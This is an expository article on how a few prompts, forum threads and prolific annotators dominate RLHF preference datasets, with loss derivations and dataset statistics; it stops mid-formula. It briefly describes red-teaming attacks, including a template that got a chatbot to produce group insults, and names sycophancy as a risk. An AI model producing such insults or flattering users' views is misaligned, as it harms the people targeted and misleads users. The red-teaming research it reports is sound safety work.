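# Prompt and contributor concentration in preference datasets

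## Preference pairs, reward models and heavy tails

A preference dataset is a collection of judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use these datasets to train reward models, which give any response a numerical score, and then use the scores to train a language model to produce responses that people prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Prompt and contributor concentration is the tendency of preference datasets to draw most of their judgements from a small share of the prompts, discussions or people. For example, well over a hundred thousand comparisons in a dataset can come from about a hundred people.

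Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect preference data and train a reward model on it, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Concentration arises in the second step. The third step, in its basic form, collects no new human feedback, so it does not correct a lopsided sample.

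### One question, four answers, six pairs

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking which one was preferred. The 2023 Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP) takes its pairs from Reddit, a forum site where anyone can vote a reply up or down. One question, from a cooking forum, asks for the best way to take raspberries apart down to the individual seeds. One reply proposes an enzyme that breaks down cellulose, and another is about the stains that raspberry juice leaves on a dress. The pair consists of the question, these two replies and a record of which reply scored higher.

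Suppose a question like this has four replies, A, B, C and D, and the votes rank them in that order. This ranking gives six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Each reply appears in three of them. The voters only scored the four replies, and a script listed the pairs. A question with two replies gives only one pair, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of replies.

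SHP keeps only some of the six pairs. Early replies collect votes simply because more people see them, so SHP includes a pair only when the higher-scoring reply was posted later. If the four replies arrived in the order D, B, C, A, five pairs remain, and B over C is dropped because B was posted before C.

Pairs like these belong to one thread, meaning a forum post with its replies or a conversation with its successive turns. Conversations can also produce long threads. On the public website LMArena (since renamed Arena), visitors give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. They can then continue the conversation with two new models, which both receive the winning response as context. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers the spring and summer of 2025, reports that the longest such session had 118 votes. About 70% of votes were the first in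 their session, and the remaining 30% or so came from visitors continuing a conversation they had already judged.

### What a reward model learns from a pair

A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer the developer has replaced with a much smaller one that produces a single number. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response and $r_\theta(x, y)$ for the score, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's adjustable parameters. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

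$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x, y_c)}}{e^{r_\theta(x, y_c)} + e^{r_\theta(x, y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A score lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

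Preference probabilities depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude that pairs can identify only score differences, since adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair share a prompt. So a pair about raspberries gives no direct information about how an answer on raspberries compares with an answer on tax law.

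Training adjusts $\theta$ so that the model assigns high probability to the preferences in the data. The quantity to minimise is the logistic loss, averaged over all $n$ pairs:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_{c,i}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_{r,i})\big)$$

The index $i$ runs over pairs, and the logarithm is natural. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the model scores both responses equally, 0.05 when it scores the chosen response 3 higher than the rejected one, and 3.05 when it scores the chosen response 3 lower.

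Prompts have no standing of their own in this formula. To see what that does, collect the terms by prompt. If prompt $p$ has $n_p$ pairs, and $\bar{\ell}_p$ is the average loss over them, then

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{p} \frac{n_p}{n}\, \bar{\ell}_p(\theta)$$

Each prompt's weight in the loss is its share of the pairs. If a dataset has 94 prompts with two responses each and one prompt with four, the four-response prompt supplies six of the 100 pairs. It therefore carries 6% of the weight, whereas an equal split across prompts would give it about 1%. Lambert also notes that, unless the developer reweights the pairs, prompts with more responses contribute more total loss because they generate more pairs.

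A prompt's share of the loss equals its share of the pairs only when the average loss is the same for every prompt. That holds at the start of training if the model scores all responses equally, since each pair then has a loss of 0.69. The shares change as training proceeds. The gradient that pushes a pair's two scores apart is proportional to $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, so pairs that the model already orders confidently have less effect. An over-represented prompt can therefore lose influence late in training, but only because the model has fitted it by then. This all follows mathematically from the loss and holds for any reward model trained on the unweighted average over pairs. Whether the extra weight makes the reward model worse on new prompts has to be tested empirically.

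### Prompt authors, response authors and judges

People can contribute to a preference pair by writing the prompt, writing the responses or judging them. On Reddit, mostly different people do these things, and SHP excludes replies by the person who asked the question. On Arena, the visitor writes the prompt and judges responses written by models. Lambert relays a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the responses. The worry is sycophancy, where a model learns to flatter the asker's views.

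A dataset can be well spread across prompts but concentrated among annotators, as MultiPref is. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as having 10,461 pairs of model responses to 5,323 distinct prompts. That is about two pairs per prompt, which is nearly as spread out as a preference dataset can be. But each pair has four separate judgements, and a pool of only 227 people made all of the nearly 42,000 judgements, an average of about 184 each.

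Preference datasets differ greatly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta collected from paid judges in five countries. The paper compares it with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH) and with PRISM, whose makers recruited a demographically balanced set of judges. The last column below divides the paper's totals.

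| Dataset | Comparisons | Judges | Mean comparisons per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 |

A "comparison" in Community Alignment is a choice of one response out of four, so it implies three pairs: the chosen response against each of the other three. The forum example gave six pairs because the votes ranked all four replies. Published dataset sizes mix counts of comparisons with counts of pairs, which are easy to confuse.

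Datasets without human judges can draw all their prompts, responses and judgments from one or two models. For *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) built 105,005 conversations about everyday requests for help. One small language model wrote both the user's side, imitating a different persona each time, and the two candidate responses. A second model judged them all. The language models they trained on this data improved quickly, then stopped improving well before the budget reached a thousand dollars. The researchers suggest that further samples from one generator and one judge add progressively less new information. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of generators or judges.

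### Heavy tails

Averages such as 65 comparisons per judge hide how unevenly the work falls. A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which a few very large values make up much of the total, and the standard example is the Pareto distribution. Let $N$ be the number of pairs that a randomly picked prompt contributes. Under a Pareto distribution,

$$P(N > n) = \left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^{-a} \quad \text{for } n \geq m$$

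where $m$ is the smallest possible value and $a$ is a positive exponent. The smaller $a$ is, the heavier the tail. (The formula treats $N$ as continuous, so for counts of pairs it is an approximation.)

With $m = 1$ and $a = 1.5$, prompts contribute three pairs each on average. Out of 100,000 prompts, about 3,200 contribute more than ten pairs, about 100 more than a hundred, and about three more than a thousand. The top 1% of prompts supply about 22% of all pairs. If pairs per prompt instead followed a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of one, nearly every prompt would contribute between zero and six pairs, the chance of a given prompt exceeding ten would be about one in 800 billion, and the top 1% would supply less than 2% of the pairs.

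Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, illustrates the contrast with human heights and town populations. The tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times the height of the shortest, whereas the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. Newman writes the law as a density proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, so the exponent $a$ above equals $\alpha - 1$. According to Newman, most power laws in nature have $\alpha$ between 2 and 3, which puts $a$ between 1 and 2. In that range the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so the average number of pairs per prompt in a sample depends a good deal on whether the sample includes one of the prompts with a very large number of pairs. Newman also warns that many real distributions follow the law only above some threshold. In that case $m$ is the threshold, and the data also include smaller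 values.

There is little evidence on the shape of the tail in preference data. SHP's creators describe both the number of comments per post and the number of pairs per post as Pareto-distributed, but they give no exponent, so this is a practitioner's report and not a fitted result. A rough check for judges is to compare the mean with the median, because a heavy tail pulls the mean well above the median (with the numbers above, the mean is 3 and the median about 1.6). The median judge made 19 comparisons in PRISM, against a mean of 18, and 67 in Community Alignment, against a mean of 65. By this check, neither dataset looks heavy-tailed among judges, which is consistent with both being organised efforts with recruited participants.

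### Preference data in use in 2026

Preference data comes from forum votes, paid judges, live platforms and AI judges. Forum data looks the oldest of these, but researchers still train on it. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, used the forum dataset SHP alongside three datasets of paid human judgements. Paid judging is expensive. Zhang and colleagues' judges earned between 28 and 90 dollars an hour depending on country and education, and Lambert describes a contract of about half a million dollars, delivered over six weeks, as small.

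AI judges have spread mainly because they cost less than human ones. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference pair costs about 1.30 dollars in labour, while a pair written and judged by models costs one to two cents. At every budget where they trained on both, the synthetic data matched or beat the human data. On requests for help, human data became competitive only at 13,000 dollars, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three base models. An AI model also judged these comparisons, and it agreed with two human checkers roughly as often as they agreed with each other. Lambert notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows their balance of human and AI preferences.

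Live platforms collect by far the most human judgements and release few of them. Arena had more than 82 million votes by late June 2026. Its July 2025 release held about 140,000 conversations, under 0.2% of that total, although the company has made other releases. The French government's equivalent, compar:IA, is much more open. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. The government publishes the data continuously, after removing conversations that contain personal data. The later release used in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) has 641,277 conversation turns but only about 208,000 human reactions. Its licence restricts responses from proprietary models to analysis and evaluation, so not all of the release can be used for training.

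SHP, HH, PRISM, Community Alignment, Arena's 2025 release and the compar:IA reactions together contain a little under 1.2 million judgements, a third of which are SHP's pairs from forum votes. This total is rough because the datasets count different units, and it leaves out smaller datasets. Arena alone has gathered about seventy votes for every public judgement in the total. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Nvidia's HelpSteer series comes closest.

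Openness also does not guarantee that researchers can measure contributor concentration. compar:IA requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers. Researchers can count the votes each prompt received, but they cannot tell whether a thousand votes came from a thousand people or from a few dozen repeat visitors.

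## Why a few prompts and threads supply most of the pairs

The number of possible pairs in a thread grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, because each response can be paired with every other. A thread with $n$ responses can yield $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 10 pairs for five responses, 45 for ten and 1,225 for fifty. A single thread with 879 responses could yield as many pairs as all of SHP, which has 385,563.

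Filtering out some pairs usually doesn't stop a few threads from supplying most of the rest. SHP keeps a pair only if the higher-scoring reply came later. If posting order were unrelated to score, about half the pairs would remain. Early replies tend to score higher, so the true share is probably lower. If half remained, a thread with fifty replies would yield about 600 pairs, roughly 120 times as many as a thread with five.

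### From replies to pairs

Squaring also makes a heavy tail heavier. Let $R$ be the number of responses in a randomly picked thread, and suppose that long threads follow a Pareto tail with exponent $a$, so that $P(R > r) \approx C r^{-a}$ for large $r$ and some constant $C$. A long thread has about $R^2/2$ pairs. It therefore has more than $n$ pairs when $R$ exceeds $\sqrt{2n}$, and the number of pairs $N$ satisfies

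$$P(N > n) \approx P\big(R > \sqrt{2n}\big) \approx C\,(2n)^{-a/2}$$

The exponent for pairs is $a/2$, half the exponent for responses. The earlier example, in which the number of pairs per prompt had an exponent of 1.5, corresponds to a forum in which the number of responses per thread has an exponent of 3. In such a forum, the top 1% of threads have about 5% of the responses but about 22% of the pairs.

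A Pareto distribution has a finite mean only if its exponent is above 1, and a finite variance only if it is above 2. The exponent for the number of pairs is half the exponent for the number of responses, so the number of pairs has a finite mean only if the response exponent is above 2, and a finite variance only if it is above 4.

| Exponent for responses, $a$ | Exponent for pairs, $a/2$ | Mean pairs per thread | Variance of pairs per thread |
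|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Below 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Between 2 and 4 | Between 1 and 2 | Finite | Infinite |
| Above 4 | Above 2 | Finite | Finite |

Any real forum has a finite average, so "infinite" here means that the average number of pairs per thread keeps rising as the sample grows. It rises because the number of pairs in the longest thread grows faster than the number of threads. With $a = 1.7$ and at least one reply per thread, the longest of 1,000 threads typically has about 58 replies and 1,700 pairs, while the longest of a million threads has about 3,400 replies and 5.7 million pairs. A sample 1,000 times larger therefore has a longest thread with more than 3,000 times as many pairs, so collecting more threads does not shrink that thread's share of the pairs. This can happen even on a forum where the average number of replies is stable, since that average is finite whenever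 $a$ is above 1.

When $a$ is between 2 and 4, the longest thread's share of the pairs falls slowly as threads are added. At $a = 3$, the longest of 1,000 threads has about 10 replies and 45 pairs, and the longest of a million has about 100 replies and 5,000 pairs. The average number of pairs per thread eventually converges, but it still varies a good deal between samples.

### Reply counts on Reddit

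The derivation holds for any forum with a Pareto tail, and two studies of Reddit suggest where the exponent lies. In *Modelling structure and predicting dynamics of discussion threads in online boards*, Medvedev, Delvenne and Lambiotte (2018) analysed all posts and comments from January 2008 to January 2015, including about 1.4 billion comments. Thread sizes had roughly the same distribution every year, close to a power law with $a = 1.7$. The pairs exponent would then be 0.85, which is inside the infinite-mean range. But the researchers drew the power-law line as a guide to the eye and did not fit it to the data.

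Thukral, Meisheri and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing behavioral trends in community driven discussion platforms like Reddit*, did fit the tail and found it much steeper. They estimated an exponent of 3.38 for 2008, among posts with more than 500 comments, and 4.10 for August 2014 to July 2015, among posts with more than 20,000. The corresponding exponents for pairs are about 1.7 and 2.05. The two studies are compatible if the distribution falls slowly over most of its range and faster at the far end. The far end hardly matters for a dataset that takes only a few dozen replies per post, so the shallower slope is the better guide.

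Both estimates include comments on other comments, whereas SHP uses only direct replies to the post. For direct replies, Medvedev and colleagues report an exponent close to 2.1. It is unclear whether this describes the density or the cumulative distribution, whose exponents differ by one. The exponent for pairs is about 1.05 if the 2.1 figure describes the cumulative distribution and 0.55 if it describes the density, so the tail of pairs is very heavy in both cases.

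These exponents are rough slopes over a limited range. *A likelihood-based framework for the analysis of discussion threads* (2012) examined three news sites and Wikipedia's discussion pages and found heavy tails on all four. Wikipedia came closest to a power law, but the fit required discarding 97% of the data, and a strict power law still failed the statistical test.

Many posts yield no pairs because they have fewer than two comments. Thukral and colleagues found that 84% of posts from 2008 had at most one comment, as did 51% of posts from 2014–15. Even before any filtering, then, all possible pairs come from half of the posts or fewer.

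### SHP and its 50-comment limit

SHP's creators chose 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts from each, so the researchers also searched for the 25 posts most similar to each of those, and ended up with at most 7,500 posts per subreddit. They kept unedited text posts with a score of at least 10 and replies with a score of at least 2. They also excluded replies by moderators and deleted accounts, and then applied the timing rule. (One line of the dataset card has this rule the wrong way round, but the introduction and the definition of the time field agree that the preferred reply is the later one.)

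The researchers read at most 50 comments from each post, which Stanford's dataset card says was to keep a small number of posts from dominating the data. One post can therefore supply no more than 1,225 pairs, or 0.3% of the dataset. Without the limit, a post with 500 usable replies could have supplied nearly 125,000 pairs, equivalent to a third of SHP.

Pairs can still be heavily concentrated in a few threads despite the limit. Suppose that the share of threads with at least $r$ replies is $r^{-1.7}$, the slope that Medvedev and colleagues drew, and that a dataset uses every pair among the first 50 replies. About one thread in 770 reaches the limit, and these threads supply 26% of the pairs. The top 1% of threads, which have 15 or more replies, supply about two-thirds. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for SHP, whose filters remove many replies. SHP's creators also suggest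 limiting the number of pairs per post during training, so they evidently thought that some concentration remained.

SHP is uneven across subreddits too. The three largest are askengineers, with 62,888 pairs, and two food subreddits, askculinary with 50,367 and askbaking with 47,647. Together they make up 42% of the dataset. The smallest, asksocialscience, has 3,041 pairs, less than 1%. Since the researchers retrieved at most 7,500 posts from each subreddit, the askengineers posts must average at least eight pairs each.

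Evidence conflicts on whether such an imbalance of topics matters. SHP's creators warn that a model trained on one subreddit, such as one about cooking, predicts preferences poorly on an unrelated one, such as one about cars. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found good transfer between topics on StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. On each of five benchmark averages, a model trained only on the mathematics site scored within 2.5 percentage points of one trained on all of StackExchange. Oversampling the rarer topics on the programming site Stack Overflow changed no benchmark average by more than 1.5 points. This comparison was controlled, but it varied the mix of topics, not the number of pairs each thread supplied. The tasks also differ, since SHP's warning is about predicting votes on other forums, while most of the WorldPM benchmarks require a reward model to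 choose between responses written by language models.

### Forum data without the quadratic growth

Developers can avoid the quadratic growth by drawing one pair from each post, so that a post with 500 comments counts as much as a post with two. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Anthropic, 2021) did this with Reddit. For each post, the researchers sampled two chains of comments that differed only in the last comment, and marked the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as better.

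Wang and colleagues likewise describe picking two responses at random from each StackExchange post and using vote totals to decide which is better. If they did this once per post, every post has equal weight in their roughly 15 million pairs. StackExchange threads are also shorter than Reddit's. Most posts have only one reply, and posts typically have fewer than six, though a few have many more. A post with five replies can supply at most 10 pairs. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a successor to SHP with between one and ten million rows, combines Reddit, which has very long threads, with StackExchange, where most are short.

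### Many judgements of one prompt

Prompts can also accumulate pairs because someone keeps judging new responses to them. In *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), users of a web app typed a description, saw two generated images, and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image and showed the user the new pair, repeating this until the user changed the prompt. Each judgement adds one pair, so the number of pairs grows linearly with the number of judgements. The tail exponent is therefore the same for both, without the halving that occurs in forum threads.

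The training set has 583,747 examples from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users, an average of 15.6 examples per prompt, 133 examples per user and nearly nine prompts per user. Very different distributions could produce these averages. Every prompt might have 15 or 16 examples, or 99% of the prompts might have 10 each and the remaining 375 about 566 each, so that 1% of the prompts would supply 36% of the data. Kirstain and colleagues warn that many examples can come from the same prompt, and that a scoring model might overfit to a small set of prompts.

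The app's one safeguard against extreme cases was a limit of 1,000 judgements per user, which the researchers raised periodically. When each prompt comes from only one person, this also limits the number of judgements on any single prompt.

### Conversations that share an opening

In a conversation with several turns, each turn can supply a pair, and the prompts of these pairs share earlier turns. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the dialogues behind the HH dataset. A worker wrote a message, a language model offered two responses, and the worker picked one. The conversation continued from that response, and the worker chose again at the next turn. A typical conversation supplied about four comparisons. The paper's three batches hold about 162,000 comparisons, which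 suggests roughly 40,000 conversations.

In a four-turn conversation, the first prompt is the worker's opening message, and each later prompt adds the response the worker picked and the worker's next message. The opening message therefore appears in all four prompts, the second message in three, the third in two and the fourth in one. A reward model processes ten user messages, of which only four are different. The number of pairs grows linearly with the number of turns, but the repeated text grows quadratically.

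Searching for identical prompts does not reveal this overlap, since each prompt is longer than the one before it. By that measure, every pair in the conversation has a prompt of its own. To find the overlap, a researcher has to group pairs by conversation or by opening message. (A prolific worker can also link conversations that have no text in common.)

Four pairs per conversation is mild concentration compared with hundreds per forum thread. Some sessions produce far more on platforms that let visitors continue for as long as they like, such as Arena, where one session had 118 votes.

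### Prompts that different people repeat

On live platforms, separate conversations can start with the same words. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) compared Arena prompts from different months, looking for exact matches and for near-duplicates, which it found by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Duplication was generally high within a month and substantial between months. Some prompts are popular, so a dataset drawn from the platform contains them many times.

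Repeated prompts add fewer pairs than long threads do. When a visitor types a popular prompt, the platform usually generates two new responses, and the visitor compares only those two. A hundred repetitions therefore give about a hundred pairs, while a hundred replies in one forum thread can give up to 4,950.

### Datasets with a fixed number of responses

When a developer decides in advance how many responses each prompt gets, no prompt can supply far more pairs than the others. Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset has 35,331 rated responses, and most of its prompts have at most four. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) took the 7,497 prompts with four or more and sampled exactly four responses for each. Every prompt then allows six pairs, or 0.013% of the total. Even a popular prompt cannot attract a long discussion in such a dataset, as it could on a forum.

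Few recent datasets report how many responses each prompt has, but in one that does, the number varies little. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts on Islamic ethics and related subjects, an average of 2.4 pairs per prompt. Experts compared responses from three models and marked the unacceptable ones. Each of these was paired with an acceptable response, usually written by an expert. Nearly 96% of prompts have exactly one accepted response, and over 91% have two or three rejected ones. No prompt has more than five of either kind, so none can supply more than 25 pairs. The few prompts with more than three of either kind arose when experts returned to a question after the available models had changed.

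Many public datasets use a small, fixed number of responses per prompt. *Preference Packing* (2026) notes that almost all open-source preference datasets consist of pairs rather than larger sets of responses. But the pair format is weak evidence that pairs are spread evenly across prompts. SHP also stores one pair per row, and a post with many replies takes up many rows.

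## Prolific contributors and what reward models learn from them

A few people can dominate a preference dataset, just as a few threads can. Bai and colleagues report that when Anthropic first reviewed the workers behind its HH dataset, early in the project, roughly 20 of them had supplied about 80% of the data. If the finished dataset had the same split among its 115 judges, the top 20 would have averaged about 6,800 comparisons each and the other 95 about 360.

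Anthropic saw something similar in its red teaming, where people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to get a chatbot to produce something harmful. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. That is about 620 each, against fewer than 30 each for everyone else. An attack was a conversation in which the worker wrote the prompts and picked the more harmful of two responses at every turn, so these people were prompt authors and judges at once. (The two figures are not fully independent, because Anthropic also used red-teaming comparisons in HH.)

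A small share of workers also did most of the work in annotation jobs that predate preference datasets. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied three long-running jobs in which workers described images, wrote questions about them or checked other workers' answers. Each job had between 2,179 and 3,913 workers, and the busiest 20% did 92%, 91% and 89% of the work.

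These shares look like a Pareto distribution, but the work is less concentrated at the very top, at least in the two jobs that involved writing. The busiest 1% did about 24% of the image descriptions and 30% of the question writing, based on the average task counts from Hata and colleagues. Under a Pareto distribution with the same share for the top 20%, the busiest 1% would have done more than three-quarters of the work. A likely reason for the difference is that workers' time is limited. The top 1% of image describers put in about 45 eight-hour days each, whereas nothing comparable limits the number of pairs in a forum thread.

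### Pay, selection and choice

Payment per task rewards speed. Ganguli and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Some workers responded by using templates, such as asking for a word starting with a given letter that insults a group of people, then changing the letter and the group. One person could quickly produce many nearly identical attacks this way. Anthropic also hired through Upwork, a freelance platform where it could pay by the hour. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations there, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it.

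Developers also concentrate the work on purpose by giving more of it to people they trust. Bai and colleagues assessed only their most prolific workers, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. For the rest of the project, they kept a list of the workers they selected and gave them more work. The researchers assumed that people who write well also judge responses well. They did not select workers for agreement with their own judgements, and later found that this agreement averaged only about 63%.

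According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers differ strikingly in how they choose annotators, and their technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all. Basic questions remain open, including how many annotators a project needs and whether they should represent the wider population.

The third cause is that participation is voluntary. A red-teamer could stop after five conversations or carry on for months. Weaker workers may be more likely to stop. In an experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues randomly varied the quality standard for accepting work. Workers who fell short of a strict standard often dropped out, while the others carried on at their usual quality. In PRISM and Community Alignment, the median judge did about as much work as the mean, which shows that organised recruitment can avoid most of this imbalance.

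### A judge's taste and a prompt author's style

Prolific judges matter to a reward model if their preferences differ from other people's. Suppose that judges compare a certain kind of pair, say a longer response against a shorter one. Judge $j$ makes a share $v_j$ of these judgements and prefers the longer response with probability $p_j$. A reward model that cannot tell the judges apart has to give one probability for all of them, and the value that minimises the logistic loss is

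$$\hat{p} = \sum_j v_j\, p_j$$

The preference probability a reward model learns is an average over judgements, so each judge counts in proportion to the number of judgements they made. Suppose 20 people make 80% of the judgements in a dataset and prefer the longer response 70% of the time, while another 95 people make the other 20% and prefer it 40% of the time. The model learns a 64% probability that the longer response is preferred, whereas an average over people would be about 45%. The model favours longer responses even though 95 of the 115 judges lean towards shorter ones.

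This derivation assumes that both groups judge similar pairs. *PEBS* (2026) makes a related point about judges who score responses from 0 to 100. Judges use the scale differently, so a model trained on their pooled scores fits an average judge who matches no actual person.

Carelessness is not the only reason judges differ. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that judges picked opposite responses in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, excluding pairs where every judge reported a tie or a slight preference. That disagreement alone could be error. Stronger evidence of taste comes from Pick-a-Pic, whose users judge images made from their own prompts. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) fitted separate weights for each user over a shared set of visual qualities. Among users with 31 to 60 training pairs, the personal weights predicted 77.1% of held-out choices, compared with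 69.3% for one shared set of weights. Random error would not produce that gap, because it does not repeat from one choice to the next. However, taste in pictures may well vary more than taste in answers to factual questions.

A reward model can also learn a person's preferences through the way they write prompts. This happens less directly, because anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out within a pair. But when the prompt's author also judges the responses, a model that recognises them from their spelling or favourite topics can predict what they like. This improves accuracy on further pairs from the same person but doesn't help with someone new. People who write responses can also have a recognisable style, and its effect does not cancel, since the two responses in a pair usually have different texts.

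### Recognising the writer

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested how much models rely on such signatures. Their three datasets contained text that paid workers wrote for language-understanding tests, not preference judgments. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA, they turned a scientific fact into a multiple-choice question, and for CommonsenseQA, they wrote a question that linked two concepts. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, to give the right answers.

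In the first experiment, they labeled each example with a code identifying its writer. The table shows the results and the share of examples written by the five most prolific writers.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share from top five writers | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
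| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |

Accuracy rose on all three, although the gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant ($p = 0.12$). Knowing the writer helps here because writers have habits that correlate with the right answer, even though a writer's identity should not help answer a science question.

The second experiment tested whether BERT could recognise the top five writers from the text alone. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA writers. It was 0.8 for the most prolific OpenBookQA writer, who had written 24% of that dataset, and below 0.5 for the MNLI writers.

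In the third experiment, Geva and colleagues removed some writers' examples from the training data and tested the model on them. They compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on a random split of the same size, where training and test data share writers. When they held out five minor contributors to OpenBookQA at a time, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points across all five trials. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, with changes ranging from −9.5 to +6.5 points on CommonsenseQA and from −4.6 to +2.5 on MNLI. The 23-point figure is imprecise because that test set had only about 44 questions and the result varied by about 8 points between runs, but a consistent drop across five different groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

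A held-out writer's questions might just be harder, so the last experiment separated difficulty from bias. The researchers held out one of the top five writers, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's examples into the training data, removing other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were simply hard, training on a few of them should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points for every top-five writer, so the problem had been unfamiliarity with the writer. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, so the differences between writers there came mostly from difficulty.

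The test does not show whether the model learned a writer's phrasing or the subjects they return to. It also does not show why the MNLI results were different. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI's larger size and more even spread of writers explain the difference, but the datasets differ in both of these and in the task.

### Reward models on judges they have not seen

OpenAI ran the closest equivalent for preference judges in 2022, using the data behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test ranked the responses. The researchers divided these judges into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth, rotating which group was held out. The reward models predicted 72.4% (± 0.4) of preferences from judges in the training groups and 69.6% (± 0.9) from judges in the held-out group.

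The loss is small. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model loses about an eighth of its lead over guessing when it is tested on new judges. The judges agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, which leaves little room for any single score to do better. OpenAI also hired a separate set of judges who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. These judges also clearly preferred the InstructGPT models to the older GPT-3.

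HH allows a rougher test, with judges from outside the crowdworker pool. On about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model, which was trained on the crowdworkers' judgements, agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. If the model had mainly learned the crowdworkers' individual habits, it should have agreed with the researchers less often than the crowdworkers did. Training on many judgements seems to have averaged some of those habits away.

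The loss here is about 3 points, compared with up to 23 in Geva's experiments. Much of the gap comes from the contributors' roles, since a writer chooses every word of an example, while a judge only chooses between two texts that, in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's data, models wrote. OpenBookQA is also small, and one person wrote nearly a quarter of it. Geva's results therefore apply more to prompt authors and human response authors than to judges, and 23 points is a poor estimate of what a reward model would lose.

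OpenAI's experiment was limited because the new judges had the same vendors, instructions and screening as the old ones, and every reward model learned from about 32 people. It also didn't isolate the effect of concentration, since it never compared a reward model trained on a few prolific judges with one trained on the same number of judgements from many people. The more recent test on Pick-a-Pic was easier in one respect, because it used new pairs from people whose earlier choices the model already had.

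### Controlling for prolific red-teamers

Ganguli and colleagues checked whether prolific workers had distorted their findings. Their main result was that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds of model showed no such trend. Since 50 people made most of the attacks, and some were much better at it than others, the result might have reflected who attacked which model.

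To check, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, which gives every worker a baseline of their own:

$$y_{ij} = b_{m(i)} + \beta h_{ij} + \gamma z_j + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

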